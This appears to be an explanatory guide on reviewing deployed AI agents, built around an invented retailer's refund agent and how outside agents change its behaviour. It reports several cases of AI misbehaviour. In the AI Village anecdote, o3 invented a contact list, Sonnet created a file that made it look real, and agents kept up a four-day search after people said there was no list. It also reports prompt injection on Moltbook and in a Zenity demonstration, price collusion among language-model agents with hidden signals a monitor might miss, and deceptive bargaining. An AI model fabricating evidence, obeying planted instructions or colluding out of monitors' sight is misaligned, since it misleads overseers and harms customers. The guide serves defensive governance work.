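The engineering lead has to attend to explain how the agent works, but should not decide alone. People who review their own design tend to look for the failures they have already thought of, which is how the retailer overlooked shopping agents in its original approval. They may also be reluctant to call months of their own work inadequate. Even an impartial engineer has no special standing to decide how much money the retailer should risk or how long its customers should wait. In a firm too small to separate these roles, the builder could at least ask someone else to choose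 and read the sample of claims.

The group must be able to change or stop the agent at the meeting, without the builder's consent. It also needs a budget, because narrowing an agent's permissions usually creates work for people. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to make people accountable for decisions that result from AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with a reviewer who can only make recommendations.

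Between reviews, staff need to be able to restrict an agent quickly. Cuneo and colleagues allow a protective response to narrow or suspend an agent's activity, but require a new decision before anyone expands it. The customer service manager could therefore cut the refund limit to $50 on a Saturday night, but could not act alone to restore it to $200 on Monday. Because narrowing makes customers with valid claims wait longer, an emergency cut should lead promptly to a review.

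### The possible decisions

The managers can choose among six decisions:

- Continue, if the evidence still supports the design. The decision is complete when the chair has recorded the reasons and the next review date.
- Continue with conditions, if the design is adequate only as long as someone does something more, such as hiring a second approver. Each condition needs a consequence, such as a lower refund limit if the deadline passes.
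- Narrow permissions, if the agent is useful but has more power than the evidence supports. The test is whether the agent fails when it tries to do what it no longer may.
- Redesign, if a lower limit would leave the underlying fault in place or make the agent pointless. This is complete when the new design has passed its tests and the managers have approved it, and until then the old design needs a decision of its own.
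- Suspend, if the managers have no version they can justify running today. Staff should confirm that the agent can't act and that people are handling its work, and the record should state what would end the suspension.
- Retire, if the retailer no longer needs the agent or can't make it adequate at a reasonable cost.

The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies that retire an agent to shut down its processes securely, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and other resources. Once the retailer has archived any records it must keep, a good test of the refund agent's retirement is to try its old payment credentials and confirm that they are rejected.

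Narrowing an agent's limits can also fail to stop actions that are already queued. Shajari describes a trading agent that queues an order under one limit. The limit then falls, but the software still carries out the order because it treats it as already approved. When the retailer lowers its refund limit, it should therefore test both a refund that was already waiting and a new one.

Every action needs one named owner, a date and a test of completion. Cuneo and colleagues ask for much the same when an assessment finds a gap, including the evidence needed to close it. "Finance matches every refund to a bank record by 9 a.m. the next day" is a much better action than "Improve monitoring of refunds", which has no clear point of completion.

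### A review record for the refund agent

In this invented example, the retailer approved the refund agent on 12 January and reviewed it on 12 October. The head of operations chaired the meeting. The limit on losses from invalid claims of up to $200 was still $15,000 a quarter.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Old actions | None, because this was the first review. |
| 2. Purpose, permissions and use | The $200 limit works. The agent still has a voucher tool from a promotion that ended in June. |
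| 3. Assumptions | All five hold, three of them narrowly. Software writes 9% of claims (limit 10%), large claims average 85 a day (limit 90), and the approver passes one invented bad claim in five (limit one). |
| 4. Performance and overrides | Auditors investigated 1,000 paid claims and found 18 invalid. Overrides fell from 8% to 3%. Wrong refusals are no more common than at approval. |
| 5. Other agents | Of the 1,000 claims, software wrote 90, of which 4 were invalid. People wrote 910, of which 14 were invalid. The numbers are too small to establish a difference. |
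| 6. Incidents | The agent paid 12 customers twice in May. Engineers fixed the cause, and it has not happened again. |
| 7. Law | Counsel found no new duty that affects the design. |
| 8. Small changes | Five, listed below. |
| 9. Continued need | Yes. The agent costs about $1 a claim, including corrections, and an employee costs about $2.50. Neither figure includes invalid refunds. |

A manager who read this table one line at a time would find nothing worrying, and the same was true of the five changes. The starting point is the $6,000 quarterly loss at approval, from 10,000 claims averaging $60, with 1% wrongly paid.

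| Change since approval | Who accepted it | Quarterly loss if this were the only change |
|---|---|---|
| Claims under $50 no longer need a photograph, so the share wrongly paid rises to 1.4% | Customer service manager | $8,400 |
| The supplier's new model wrongly pays 1.3% | Engineering lead | $7,800 |
| Small furniture goes on sale, and the average claim rises to $75 | Nobody on the refund team | $7,500 |
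| Claims rise to 13,000 a quarter | Nobody | $7,800 |
| The daily cap on the agent's refunds rises from $10,000 to $14,000 | Finance manager | $6,000 |
| All five together | | $17,550 |

Together, the changes raise the loss to $17,550, which is the auditors' figure of 1.8% applied to 13,000 claims averaging $75. Their effects multiply because the agent now wrongly pays a larger share of more claims, and each claim is worth more. Each change alone would leave the loss far below $15,000, and adding the separate increases to the original $6,000 would give only $13,500.

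Two controls should have caught this. The dashboard alarm was set for error rates above 2.5%, which was right when the agent handled $600,000 of claims a quarter, because 2.5% of that is the $15,000 limit. The agent now handles $975,000 a quarter, so an error rate of just over 1.5% exceeds the limit, but nobody had recalculated the alarm threshold. The daily cap worked at first. When refunds kept reaching it in August, the finance manager raised it so that customers wouldn't have to wait, and didn't ask why refunds had grown.

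The engineering lead argued for continuing until the auditors had a larger sample. The objection was reasonable because the 95% interval for the error rate implies a quarterly loss of about $11,000 to $28,000, and the lower end is within the limit. The chair still decided to narrow the agent's permissions because the best estimate was over the limit, the managers no longer had good evidence that the design was adequate, and narrowing the permissions unnecessarily would mainly slow refunds for some customers. The record includes the engineering lead's objection.

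Lowering the limit to $100 sends about another 2,600 claims a quarter to an employee, or 29 a day. Added to the existing 85 a day, that is too many for one approver, so the second approver has to start before the limit changes. The managers also brought back the photograph requirement, which they expect to reduce the share of invalid claims to about 1.4%. If approvers still miss one bad claim in five, the expected loss on claims of up to $200 falls to about $9,300 a quarter. But the loss could still be about $16,000 if the true error rate is near the top of the auditors' range, so the managers ordered a second sample.

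| Action | Owner | Due | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second approver | Customer service manager | 16 October | Both approvers have worked a full day on live claims |
| Remove the voucher tool | Engineering lead | 16 October | The agent tries to issue a test voucher and fails |
| Lower the limit to $100 | Engineering lead | 19 October | Two test refunds of $101, one new and one already in the queue, wait for approval |
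| Require a photograph for every claim | Customer service manager | 19 October | Ten test claims without photographs all receive a request for one |
| Return the daily cap to $10,000 and recalculate the error alarm | Finance manager | 19 October | Test data above each threshold alerts the head of operations |
| Investigate 2,000 more paid claims | Internal audit | 11 December | The head of operations has the results, with separate figures for claims that software wrote |

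The $100 limit has no expiry date. If the December sample is reassuring, the managers can meet to consider raising it, but the agent does not get its old permissions back automatically.

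## How do other deployed agents change what a design does?

The larger sample that the retailer's managers ordered in October will show how the refund agent handles this autumn's shopping agents, but not whether the result will hold once there are more shopping agents, or better ones. To judge that, the managers need to understand how agents affect each other.

The result of any test depends on both the design and whatever it interacted with during the test. Other agents can change that result mainly by passing on errors, pursuing conflicting goals, all reacting in the same way, or adapting to an agent while it adapts to them. This list condenses a longer one by Reid and colleagues.

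### Errors passed along

Someone may catch an agent's mistake, but if a second agent takes the wrong output as its input, it builds on that mistake. Barrak, whose study Reid and colleagues cite, examined a chain of three agents in which one made a plan, one carried it out and one criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

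Adding a second agent as a checker may therefore catch fewer errors than a manager would expect, particularly if both agents run on similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and reports that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Reid and colleagues describe an error that spread without any agent repeating it in the AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share a digital workspace. Four agents were organising an event in mid-2025 when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, while people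 repeatedly told them that there was no list. This is a single anecdote, but in this case using models from different companies was not enough to stop the error from spreading.

Agents from different companies can cause an error even when each works as intended. Suppose the retailer's system and a shopping agent both use a field called "returned". The retailer uses it to mean that the kettle is back in the warehouse, while the shopping agent's developer uses it to mean that the customer has booked a courier. The refund agent then pays for kettles the retailer hasn't received. Reid and colleagues warn that a fixed message format doesn't prevent this, because two organisations can attach different meanings to the same field.

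Attackers can use the same route on purpose by planting text that contains an instruction for any agent that reads it. An agent that follows the instruction may copy it into its own messages. Riegler and Gautam, whom Reid and colleagues cite, counted 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't measure how often these attempts work.

### Conflicting goals

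The retailer's interests conflicted with some of its customers' long before anyone used a shopping agent, but software doesn't get tired of arguing about a kettle the way a person does.

Suppose the refund agent pays one invalid claim in ten, and a refused claimant can resubmit the claim in different words. Someone who tries once succeeds 10% of the time. A shopping agent that rewrites and resubmits the claim until it succeeds, up to five attempts in total, succeeds about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) if each decision is independent. The figure would be lower if the refund agent tends to repeat its decisions, and higher if the shopping agent uses each refusal to improve the next attempt. Either way, the retailer loses more money on invalid claims, even though its agent is no worse at judging each submission.

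All of this can happen without the customer asking for it. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what a person meant by an instruction and how an agent carries it out. A customer who says "Get my money back" hasn't specified how many attempts are fair. They also report that simulated trading agents have bargained in bad faith, for example by misstating their position to secure a deal.

A deployer's results can also worsen because a counterparty has bought a better model. Zhu and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, found that more capable agents get significantly better outcomes when they negotiate with other agents. A deployer will not learn about its counterparties' updates by testing those from its own supplier.

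Agents can also conflict inside one company. Reid and colleagues give the example of several agents that share a daily allowance of paid calls to an outside service. Each does its job best by using the service freely, so together they exhaust the allowance well before it resets, and all of them stall. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models with neutral instructions quickly used up a shared resource, such as a fishery, in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Testing any one agent alone would probably have missed the problem.

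### Many agents reacting alike

People make similar decisions at different times and for different reasons, which spreads out their effects. Agents that use the same few models and read the same news can all act within minutes of each other.

For example, suppose 3,000 of the retailer's customers own a kettle that turns out to be faulty. If they file their own claims, the claims might arrive over several months. But if a popular shopping agent files for all of them on the afternoon of the announcement, the refund agent receives $180,000 of valid claims at once, at $60 each. Its cap of $10,000 a day, which was meant to limit losses, then delays refunds that the retailer owes, and the last customer waits at least 18 days.

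Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a similar risk in insurance and energy retail. One seller cuts its price slightly, thousands of consumer agents switch to it, the seller raises its price in response, and the agents move to the next-cheapest seller. The nearest real precedent they offer is the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading contributed to a fall in which US shares briefly lost roughly $1 trillion in value.

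There is better experimental evidence that shopping agents share habits. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which language-model agents bought from other language-model agents. Each buying agent represented a customer who wanted, for instance, a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It could search, exchange messages with sellers' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

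A purchase counted as a success only if it included every item and amenity the customer wanted. The researchers valued a success at twice the average price of the items and subtracted the price paid, then added up the results for all customers. They repeated each experiment five times. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

When the researchers gave each buying agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. The agents did worse with an ordinary word-based search, and worse still when it returned more results. In the restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses,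 however many they could see.

All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which Bansal and colleagues found gave speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality. Suppose a restaurant's agent waits two minutes for a manager to approve each offer. Human customers might hardly notice, but buying agents that favour the first offer would mostly have ordered elsewhere. The change in customers would make the same safeguard much more expensive, and the restaurant would be under pressure to remove it.

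The exact numbers probably won't last, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Bansal and colleagues also suspect that their own design choices caused part of the harm from longer lists. The result more likely to last is that the same models did nearly as well as possible in one setting and much worse in another.

### Mutual adaptation at German petrol stations

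The best field evidence that a design's effects depend on other deployed agents comes from pricing software unrelated to language models. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The software learns from past prices, sales and costs, sets a price, and adjusts it based on the result. Its developers say most buyers let it run without human intervention.

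In an early draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) called economic theory's predictions about pricing software "ambiguous and conflicting". Such software might increase competition by forecasting demand better, but it might also reduce competition by reacting instantly to rivals, because a price cut is profitable only until the rival matches it.

Suppose two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre, earning €400. One cuts its price by a cent, wins 1,000 litres a day from the other, and earns €420. Once the rival matches the cut, each station sells 5,000 litres again, at a margin of 7 cents, and earns €350. If the rival takes a week to respond, the first station makes an extra €140 in that time. If the rival's software responds within minutes, the first station gains almost nothing and then loses €50 a day. An owner or a program that learns this will stop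 cutting prices.

The researchers had detailed price data because Germany requires stations to disclose their prices. They didn't know which stations used the software, since, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, explain, such information is rarely available. They inferred it from four kinds of behaviour:

- how many times a day the station changed its price;
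- how quickly it responded to competitors' changes;
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each station, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week in which each of four measures of behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

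Comparing adopters with other stations would have been misleading, because a station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its profits. For example, a new, more ambitious manager could adopt the software and also raise profits in other ways. The researchers therefore relied on decisions at the brand's headquarters, which may subsidise the technology for its stations. They couldn't observe those decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

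In their summary of the accepted paper, two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. (Reid and colleagues put the second figure at roughly 36%.) Assad and colleagues found no increase where only some of the stations had adopted.

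Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software worked mainly by predicting demand, margins should also have risen at stations without them. Clark and Ershov add that in markets where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This matches the arithmetic above.

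There are several reasons for caution:

- The method must have misclassified some stations, because a station can change its pricing habits for other reasons.
- The stand-in for headquarters' decisions works only if brands that promoted the software weren't also doing something else that raised margins.
- The size of the effect depends on the version of the study. An earlier working paper by Assad gives 9% overall, and for markets with two stations, no change if one adopted and 28% if both did.
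- Nobody could see whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) reports wide adoption of one supplier's software, from a2i Systems, so some of them may have. A shared program could coordinate prices in ways that separate ones could not.
- Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

However, the pattern was the same in both versions, and a normal approval test would have missed it. An owner who tried the software while the station across the road still set prices by hand would probably have seen little change in margins and concluded that it had little effect. The effect appeared after the neighbour adopted the software too. A conventional review might still have missed it afterwards, because the station was making more money and the extra money came from its customers.

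### Language-model agents that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices against each other in a simulated market. They told each agent to maximise its own long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating. The agents' prices settled above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. The wording that led to higher prices also led the agents to write more about avoiding price wars.

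Reviewing instructions one agent at a time may miss risks that depend on other agents. An instruction such as "focus on long-term profit" looks harmless, and may be for an agent with no rivals, but it could cause harm when the agent has them.

Later work examines coordination that is harder to detect. Reid and colleagues note that agents which discuss prices openly leave messages for a monitor to read, while agents that only watch each other's prices leave none. Agents might also hide signals in their choice of words or in the size and timing of their bids. Buscemi and colleagues, whom they cite, found that GPT-4o agents in repeated two-player games could develop the simple, repetitive signals that hidden coordination would need. The study doesn't show whether agents in a real market would use such signals.

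Simulated markets have few sellers and customers who follow a formula, so the size of their price increases is a poor guide to what would happen in a real shop. The German study used real customers but a different kind of software. On this evidence, it seems plausible but unproven that language-model agents could raise prices in a real market without anyone intending it, particularly where rivals' prices are public.

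### Why a good test goes stale

A test can go out of date because the world changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, or because deploying agents helps create the conditions that any later test would have to cover. Reid and colleagues call the second case "performative", a term they borrow from machine-learning research.

Their example is a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers compete for scarce slots. Agents are expected to respond faster, and the others have adapted their strategies. The original result was correct, but it doesn't show how the agent performs under these new conditions.

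The same could happen with the refund agent. Suppose employees used to take four days to settle a claim, and the agent takes two minutes. That speed gives developers of shopping agents a good reason to add a refund feature, so the design's success would help replace human claimants with software.

A small trial before launch helps only partly. The retailer will find many ordinary faults if it lets its agent handle 2% of claims for a month, but few developers will change their products in response to 2% of one shop's refunds. A test of pricing software at one petrol station has the same weakness.

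The assumption register has a related gap. People wrote nearly all of the 300 old claims that the engineering lead reruns each week, so the refund agent could pass every time while doing badly on the claims it now receives. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour against a fixed internal baseline and also updating tests to match current conditions. The retailer needs both to tell whether the agent or the claims have changed. If results get worse on both the old claims and a fresh sample, the agent has probably changed. If they get worse only on the fresh sample, the claims have probably changed, and going back to the old model won't help.

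The fresh sample costs the most, but the retailer's auditors already investigate recent claims, so the retailer could add those claims to the test set at little extra cost.

### How common are these interactions?

Most companies do not yet run anything like a market of agents. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and start-ups that supply agents, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Companies had several agents but weren't connecting them across business functions. The main exception was programming, where one agent hands parts of a task to others that work in parallel.

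The agents that dealt with the public mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits. Some systems passed a query from a general agent to a specialist one, but they handed over the full context once, with no back-and-forth, and often only one agent was active at a time. Even automated negotiation usually had a person on the other side. For example, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, whose negotiators are human for now.

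By contrast, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes systems of several agents working together as common. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because IMDA includes specialised agents that work in sequence or under a supervisor within one system, while Reid and colleagues were looking for connections between separate business functions. Neither source counts deployments, and Reid and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of a fast-moving field.

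More importantly, counting only deliberate coordination would miss many of the problems in this section. The petrol stations' programs didn't need to be connected to each other, because they could all read the same public prices. A file misled the agents in the AI Village. An organisation can truthfully report that it hasn't connected its agents to anything and still be exposed to these problems.

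Companies' agents are also increasingly exposed to agents from outside. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are starting to use companies' customer services. Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to pay, and IMDA lists agent commerce protocols from OpenAI, Alipay and Google. Agents can now shop and pay, but these launches aren't evidence of how many do. Agents also increasingly write the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research which found that the share of tools with signs of AI authorship on one common type of server rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

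On this evidence, a few kinds of deployment need the analysis now, and many others can wait.

| Deployment | How other agents reach it | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that sets prices or places bids | Rivals' software sees its prices and responds | Whether margins rose after rivals automated, even if the rise is welcome |
| A public agent that pays, refunds or changes accounts | Customers' agents use the same form as customers | Repeated attempts, sudden waves of claims, and separate results for software |
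| An agent that buys or negotiates | Suppliers can automate their side without notice | Whether terms are getting worse compared with those a person obtains |
| Several agents that share files, memory or code | Each one reads what the others leave behind | Whether staff can trace a stored fact to its source |
| An agent that reads public web pages or uses public tools | Other agents write the pages and the tools | Whether it obeys instructions hidden in what it reads |

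A research assistant can usually wait for the next scheduled review if it works alone on a company's own documents and an employee checks its answers. A scheduling assistant is less obvious, because it may already be interacting with colleagues' assistants through a shared calendar. The refund agent belongs in the second row of the table, and its managers shouldn't wait for the next scheduled review, because software already writes 9% of its claims.

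## How can a review account for agents the deployer does not control?

The retailer has no authority over its customers' shopping agents and cannot read their instructions. It can still find where they affect its systems, test how the refund agent handles them, and limit how much it could lose. Suppose its managers do this in November, while the auditors are still working on the larger sample.

### List every agent with a link

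A good way to start is to write down everything the refund agent reads, writes, spends or waits for, and then find out what else uses each of those things. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, so a shared file is enough. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Other agent | Who runs it | Link to the refund agent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
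| Shopping agents | Many developers, for customers | The refund form | They rewrite and resubmit refused claims |
| Warehouse agent | The retailer | Marks items as returned in the order system | The refund agent pays for a kettle that nobody sent back |
| Collection agent | The courier, under contract | Sends messages confirming collection | "Collected" may mean only that a driver has a booking |
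| Listings agent | The retailer | Writes the product descriptions that the refund agent checks complaints against | An invented feature makes complaints look valid |
| Stock-ordering agent | The retailer | Reads refund totals | After a wave of false claims, it stops ordering a good kettle |
| Campaign agent | The retailer's marketing department | Shares an account with the model's supplier | A big promotion uses up the account's allowance, and refunds stall |
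| Approver's office assistant | The company that sells it | Summarises the approval queue | The approver reads the summary instead of the claims |
| Other retailers' refund agents | Competitors | Deal with the same shopping agents | Developers adapt their agents to a competitor's rules, then use the same tactics here |

The last four exchange no messages with the refund agent, so a diagram of the retailer's software would probably omit them. The office assistant deserves particular attention because it affects a safeguard. The retailer counts the approver as a human check, but if the approver relies on the assistant's summaries, a language model does part of the checking. Reid and colleagues report that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, so non-technical staff get them by default. Managers may need to ask the approver whether they use one, because nobody would have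 proposed the assistant as a change to the refund agent.

The refund agent also needs a row for itself if several copies run at once. Each copy has its own context, so two copies could handle the same claim without either having a record of the other's work. The model's supplier belongs in the description of the design rather than in a row of its own, because Reid and colleagues treat a deployer and its supplier as jointly running one agent.

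The retailer can't list shopping agents one by one, but it can give them a single row with an estimate of their share of claims and a note on how staff recognise them. Mastercard's service for agents, for example, lets a merchant see that an agent made the purchase. A refund claim on such an order may well come from an agent too. Other agents will use the ordinary form without declaring themselves, and Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to check for humans. Any count based on declared agents is therefore a minimum.

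Links can also appear while an agent is running. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. The engineering lead should therefore compare the list with the log of every address the refund agent has contacted, and block any address the agent doesn't need.

### Sort the links into three tiers

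Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share. The tier largely determines what a deployer can see, test and change.

| Tier | What the deployer can see | What it can test | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | Every agent's settings, permissions and logs | The whole system, including deliberate faults | Any agent and any link |
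| Federated governance: several organisations share agreed rules | Its own side, and whatever the rules require others to share | Its own agent alone, or the whole system if the others take part | Its own agent, and the rules if the others agree |
| Open environments: no common authority | Its own records, and what counterparties send | Its own agent against imitation counterparties | Its own agent, and whether to deal with the others at all |

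The refund agent has links in all three tiers. The retailer governs the warehouse agent, shares a contract with the courier, and has no agreement with the developers of shopping agents. The managers should classify each link separately, but then treat the refund agent as operating in an open environment, because a problem can enter through its least governed link. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may misclassify systems built for human customers as singular governance, when one customer's agent is enough to change the tier.

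Some links could belong to more than one tier. When a customer logs in and accepts terms of use that cover agents, Reid and colleagues would place that customer's agent under federated governance only if the retailer can rely on the customer to follow the terms. A rule against false claims has some force if the retailer is willing to close accounts, but little if customers can quickly open new ones.

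The tiers can also apply within a single company, because Reid and colleagues allow an "organisation" to be a division or team. Marketing controls the campaign agent, customer service controls the refund agent, and neither department can change the other's. The two departments are effectively under federated governance unless someone with authority over both is willing to use that authority.

### Choose which interactions to test

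A company with 20 agents has 190 pairs of agents (20 × 19 ÷ 2). Testing them all at half a day each would take 95 working days, and some of the agents would probably change before the testing was finished. Managers can use the list of links to rule out pairs whose agents don't affect each other. If 30 linked pairs remain, they can choose which to test based on how much harm each link could cause, whether the company could undo that harm, and what has changed since the last test.

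The first two questions resemble a test that IMDA recommends for single agents, which assesses risk by the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. Reversibility matters even more between organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot take back a commitment or a data transfer on its own once another party has received it. It has to rely on cooperation, a dispute process or the law, all of which take much longer than the original action. An employee can correct a wrong entry in the retailer's stock records in ten minutes, but the retailer may never recover a refund paid to a stranger.

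Shopping agents rank first on all three questions. They can cause most of the retailer's losses, the money is hard to recover, and few claimants were shopping agents when the managers approved the design. The warehouse agent comes next, because a wrong "returned" entry leads directly to a payment. The approver's assistant is worth an early test because nobody knows when the approver started using it. The stock-ordering agent can wait, since a buyer can reorder the kettle.

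The managers shouldn't average the three answers into one score. They should test any link that could cause severe, permanent harm, even if nothing seems to have changed, because the deployer often doesn't hear about changes on the other side.

Testing agents in pairs can miss problems that only appear in larger groups. Suppose the refund, campaign and listings agents share an allowance of 1,000 model requests a minute, and each makes up to 400 when busy. Any two would pass the test with 800 requests, but all three would make 1,200 and some requests would fail, possibly halfway through a refund. Twenty agents form 1,140 groups of three, so testing every group isn't practical. It's better to group the agents that share an account, file or queue and test each group at its busiest expected load.

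### Run the tests

A test is useful only if its result holds in real work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this validity, which includes whether a test measures what it is supposed to, gives consistent results, and agrees with real outcomes. They recommend combining several methods and increasing exposure to possible harm in stages, because nobody understands language models well enough to rely on one method.

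For agents that the retailer governs, the most informative method is a whole-system trial. Engineers connect copies of the refund, warehouse, listings and campaign agents to a payment system that moves no money, and let them work through several weeks of old orders. They then introduce faults, as Reid and colleagues suggest. They might stop the warehouse agent from answering, return a damaged order record, or make two tools give contradictory results. They record whether the other agents contain the fault, make it worse or recover from it.

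Someone has to decide which agents these trials include, and an agent left out may be the one that causes trouble. A single run without problems is weak evidence because language models' answers vary, and repeated runs with many agents are expensive. A small live trial adds real customers, but employees tend to watch it closely and may correct problems by hand that nobody would notice after a full launch.

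The retailer can build imitations of shopping agents. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible counterparties, which could include copies of the deployer's own agent. Copies are easy to make, but they are likely to share the refund agent's habits and blind spots, so the retailer also needs imitations built on other models. It could also have employees submit test claims through popular shopping agents, as an ordinary customer would. The retailer would then have to guess much less about how those products behave, at least until their developers update them.

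Some of the imitations should be hostile. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues that Reid and colleagues cite, agents given the role of deceiver won 70% of games of Werewolf, a party game that is roughly balanced between competent human players. The result is a reason to doubt that an agent will recognise a dishonest counterparty, although Werewolf differs from a refund dispute. A tester can play a claimant who lies, changes the story and offers fake receipts. If the tester gets paid, the retailer has found a weakness, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out weaknesses, because no set of tests can cover every tactic a determined counterparty might use.

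The retailer can hold a joint trial with the courier, in which both companies connect their current agents to a shared test system. Of the three methods, only this one includes the other company's real agent. Reid and colleagues consider simulated counterparties less valid than joint tests because a simulation depends on the deployer's assumptions about how others build their agents.

A joint trial still won't show everything that happens in live use. The courier might bring a different version of its agent from the one it runs, or leave out commercially sensitive instructions. Reid and colleagues add that failures such as collusion and deceptive bargaining appear only when the participants have genuinely different goals, so a trial between cooperating partners could miss them. The developers of the most aggressive shopping agents are also unlikely to volunteer. Joint trials work best for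 finding misunderstandings between partners, such as the two meanings of "collected".

### Compare old and current agents with old and current counterparties

If the refund agent now does worse, its managers need to know whether the cause is a change in the agent, a change in its counterparties, or the combination of the two. They can find out by testing the old and new versions of the agent against both the old and the new counterparties.

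Suppose the engineering lead still has access to the model from January. The retailer has restored the photograph rule and the test uses only claims under $100, so the model is the main difference between the two versions of the agent. To represent January's counterparties, the team creates simulated claimants from that month's records, and nearly all of them submit a claim only once. To represent November's, it uses shopping agents that reword and resubmit refused claims. The team tests each version of the agent against each group of claimants, using 500 invented claims per combination, all of which the agent should refuse. The agent succeeds on a claim if it never pays it, however many times the claimant tries.

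| Share of invalid claims refused | January's counterparties | November's counterparties |
|---|---|---|
| January's refund agent | 90% | 86% |
| November's refund agent | 87% | 70% |

Success fell by 20 percentage points between January's conditions and November's. Changing only the agent lowers it by 3 points, from 90% to 87%, and changing only the counterparties lowers it by 4, from 90% to 86%. If the two effects simply added up, the current agent would refuse 83% of invalid claims from current counterparties. It refuses 70%. The remaining 13 points are the interaction, which is the part of the fall that occurs only when both changes are present:

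(70 − 87) − (86 − 90) = −13

Transcripts could explain it. In this example, January's model nearly always repeated its refusal when it received a reworded claim. The new model explains which detail was missing and then considers the next version afresh. The difference between the models mattered little with January's claimants, because few of them tried again, but shopping agents add the missing detail and resubmit.

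How much harm the new model did depends on the counterparties. It lowered performance by 3 points with January's counterparties and by 16 with November's. Going back to the old model would recover 16 of the 20 points, but the managers would have concluded from the previous section's simpler check on old and fresh claims that it wouldn't help.

With 500 claims in each combination, the 95% interval for the interaction is roughly 7 to 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The separate effects of 3 and 4 points are too small to distinguish clearly from no change. These intervals are calculated as if every claim were independent and the imitations were accurate, so the true uncertainty is larger. Shopping agents also write only a minority of the retailer's claims, so its overall losses have grown by much less than the table might suggest. The team also has to repeat the test with valid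 claims, because an agent that refused every claim would score 100% on the current test.

To make this comparison possible, the retailer should keep its imitation claimants from each review and run January's model against current counterparties before the supplier retires it. After that, nobody can fill in the top right cell of the table.

### Turn the findings into design changes

The retailer could return to January's model, but only until the supplier retires it. A more lasting response is to limit the number of attempts each claimant gets. In the previous section's example, allowing two attempts instead of five would cut an invalid claim's chance of success from 41% to 19%. The refund agent could send a third attempt to an employee, so that a valid but badly written claim is still considered.

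The limit on attempts should apply to each order, not each account, because a claimant can open a hundred accounts in an afternoon but has to spend money to create a hundred orders. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. The daily cap on all refunds covers cases in which someone gets around the limit on attempts.

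A delay before a commitment becomes final gives people time to step in. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Its owner meant to allow only $10,000 and corrects the figure during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A check just before the commitment would have stopped the purchase, and a cooling-off period would have let the owner cancel it. The retailer could hold refunds to first-time customers for a day. This would make honest customers wait, so it is worth doing only if someone examines the held refunds.

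The courier's contract can include a notice-of-change clause, which might require 30 days' warning and access to a test version before the courier changes its agent's model, its tools or the meaning of a shared field. The clause should also specify what the retailer may do if the new version fails a joint test, such as staying on the old one for another month. The courier can't give notice of changes it doesn't know about, such as unannounced changes by its model supplier, so it should agree to repeat a fixed set of tests and report the results.

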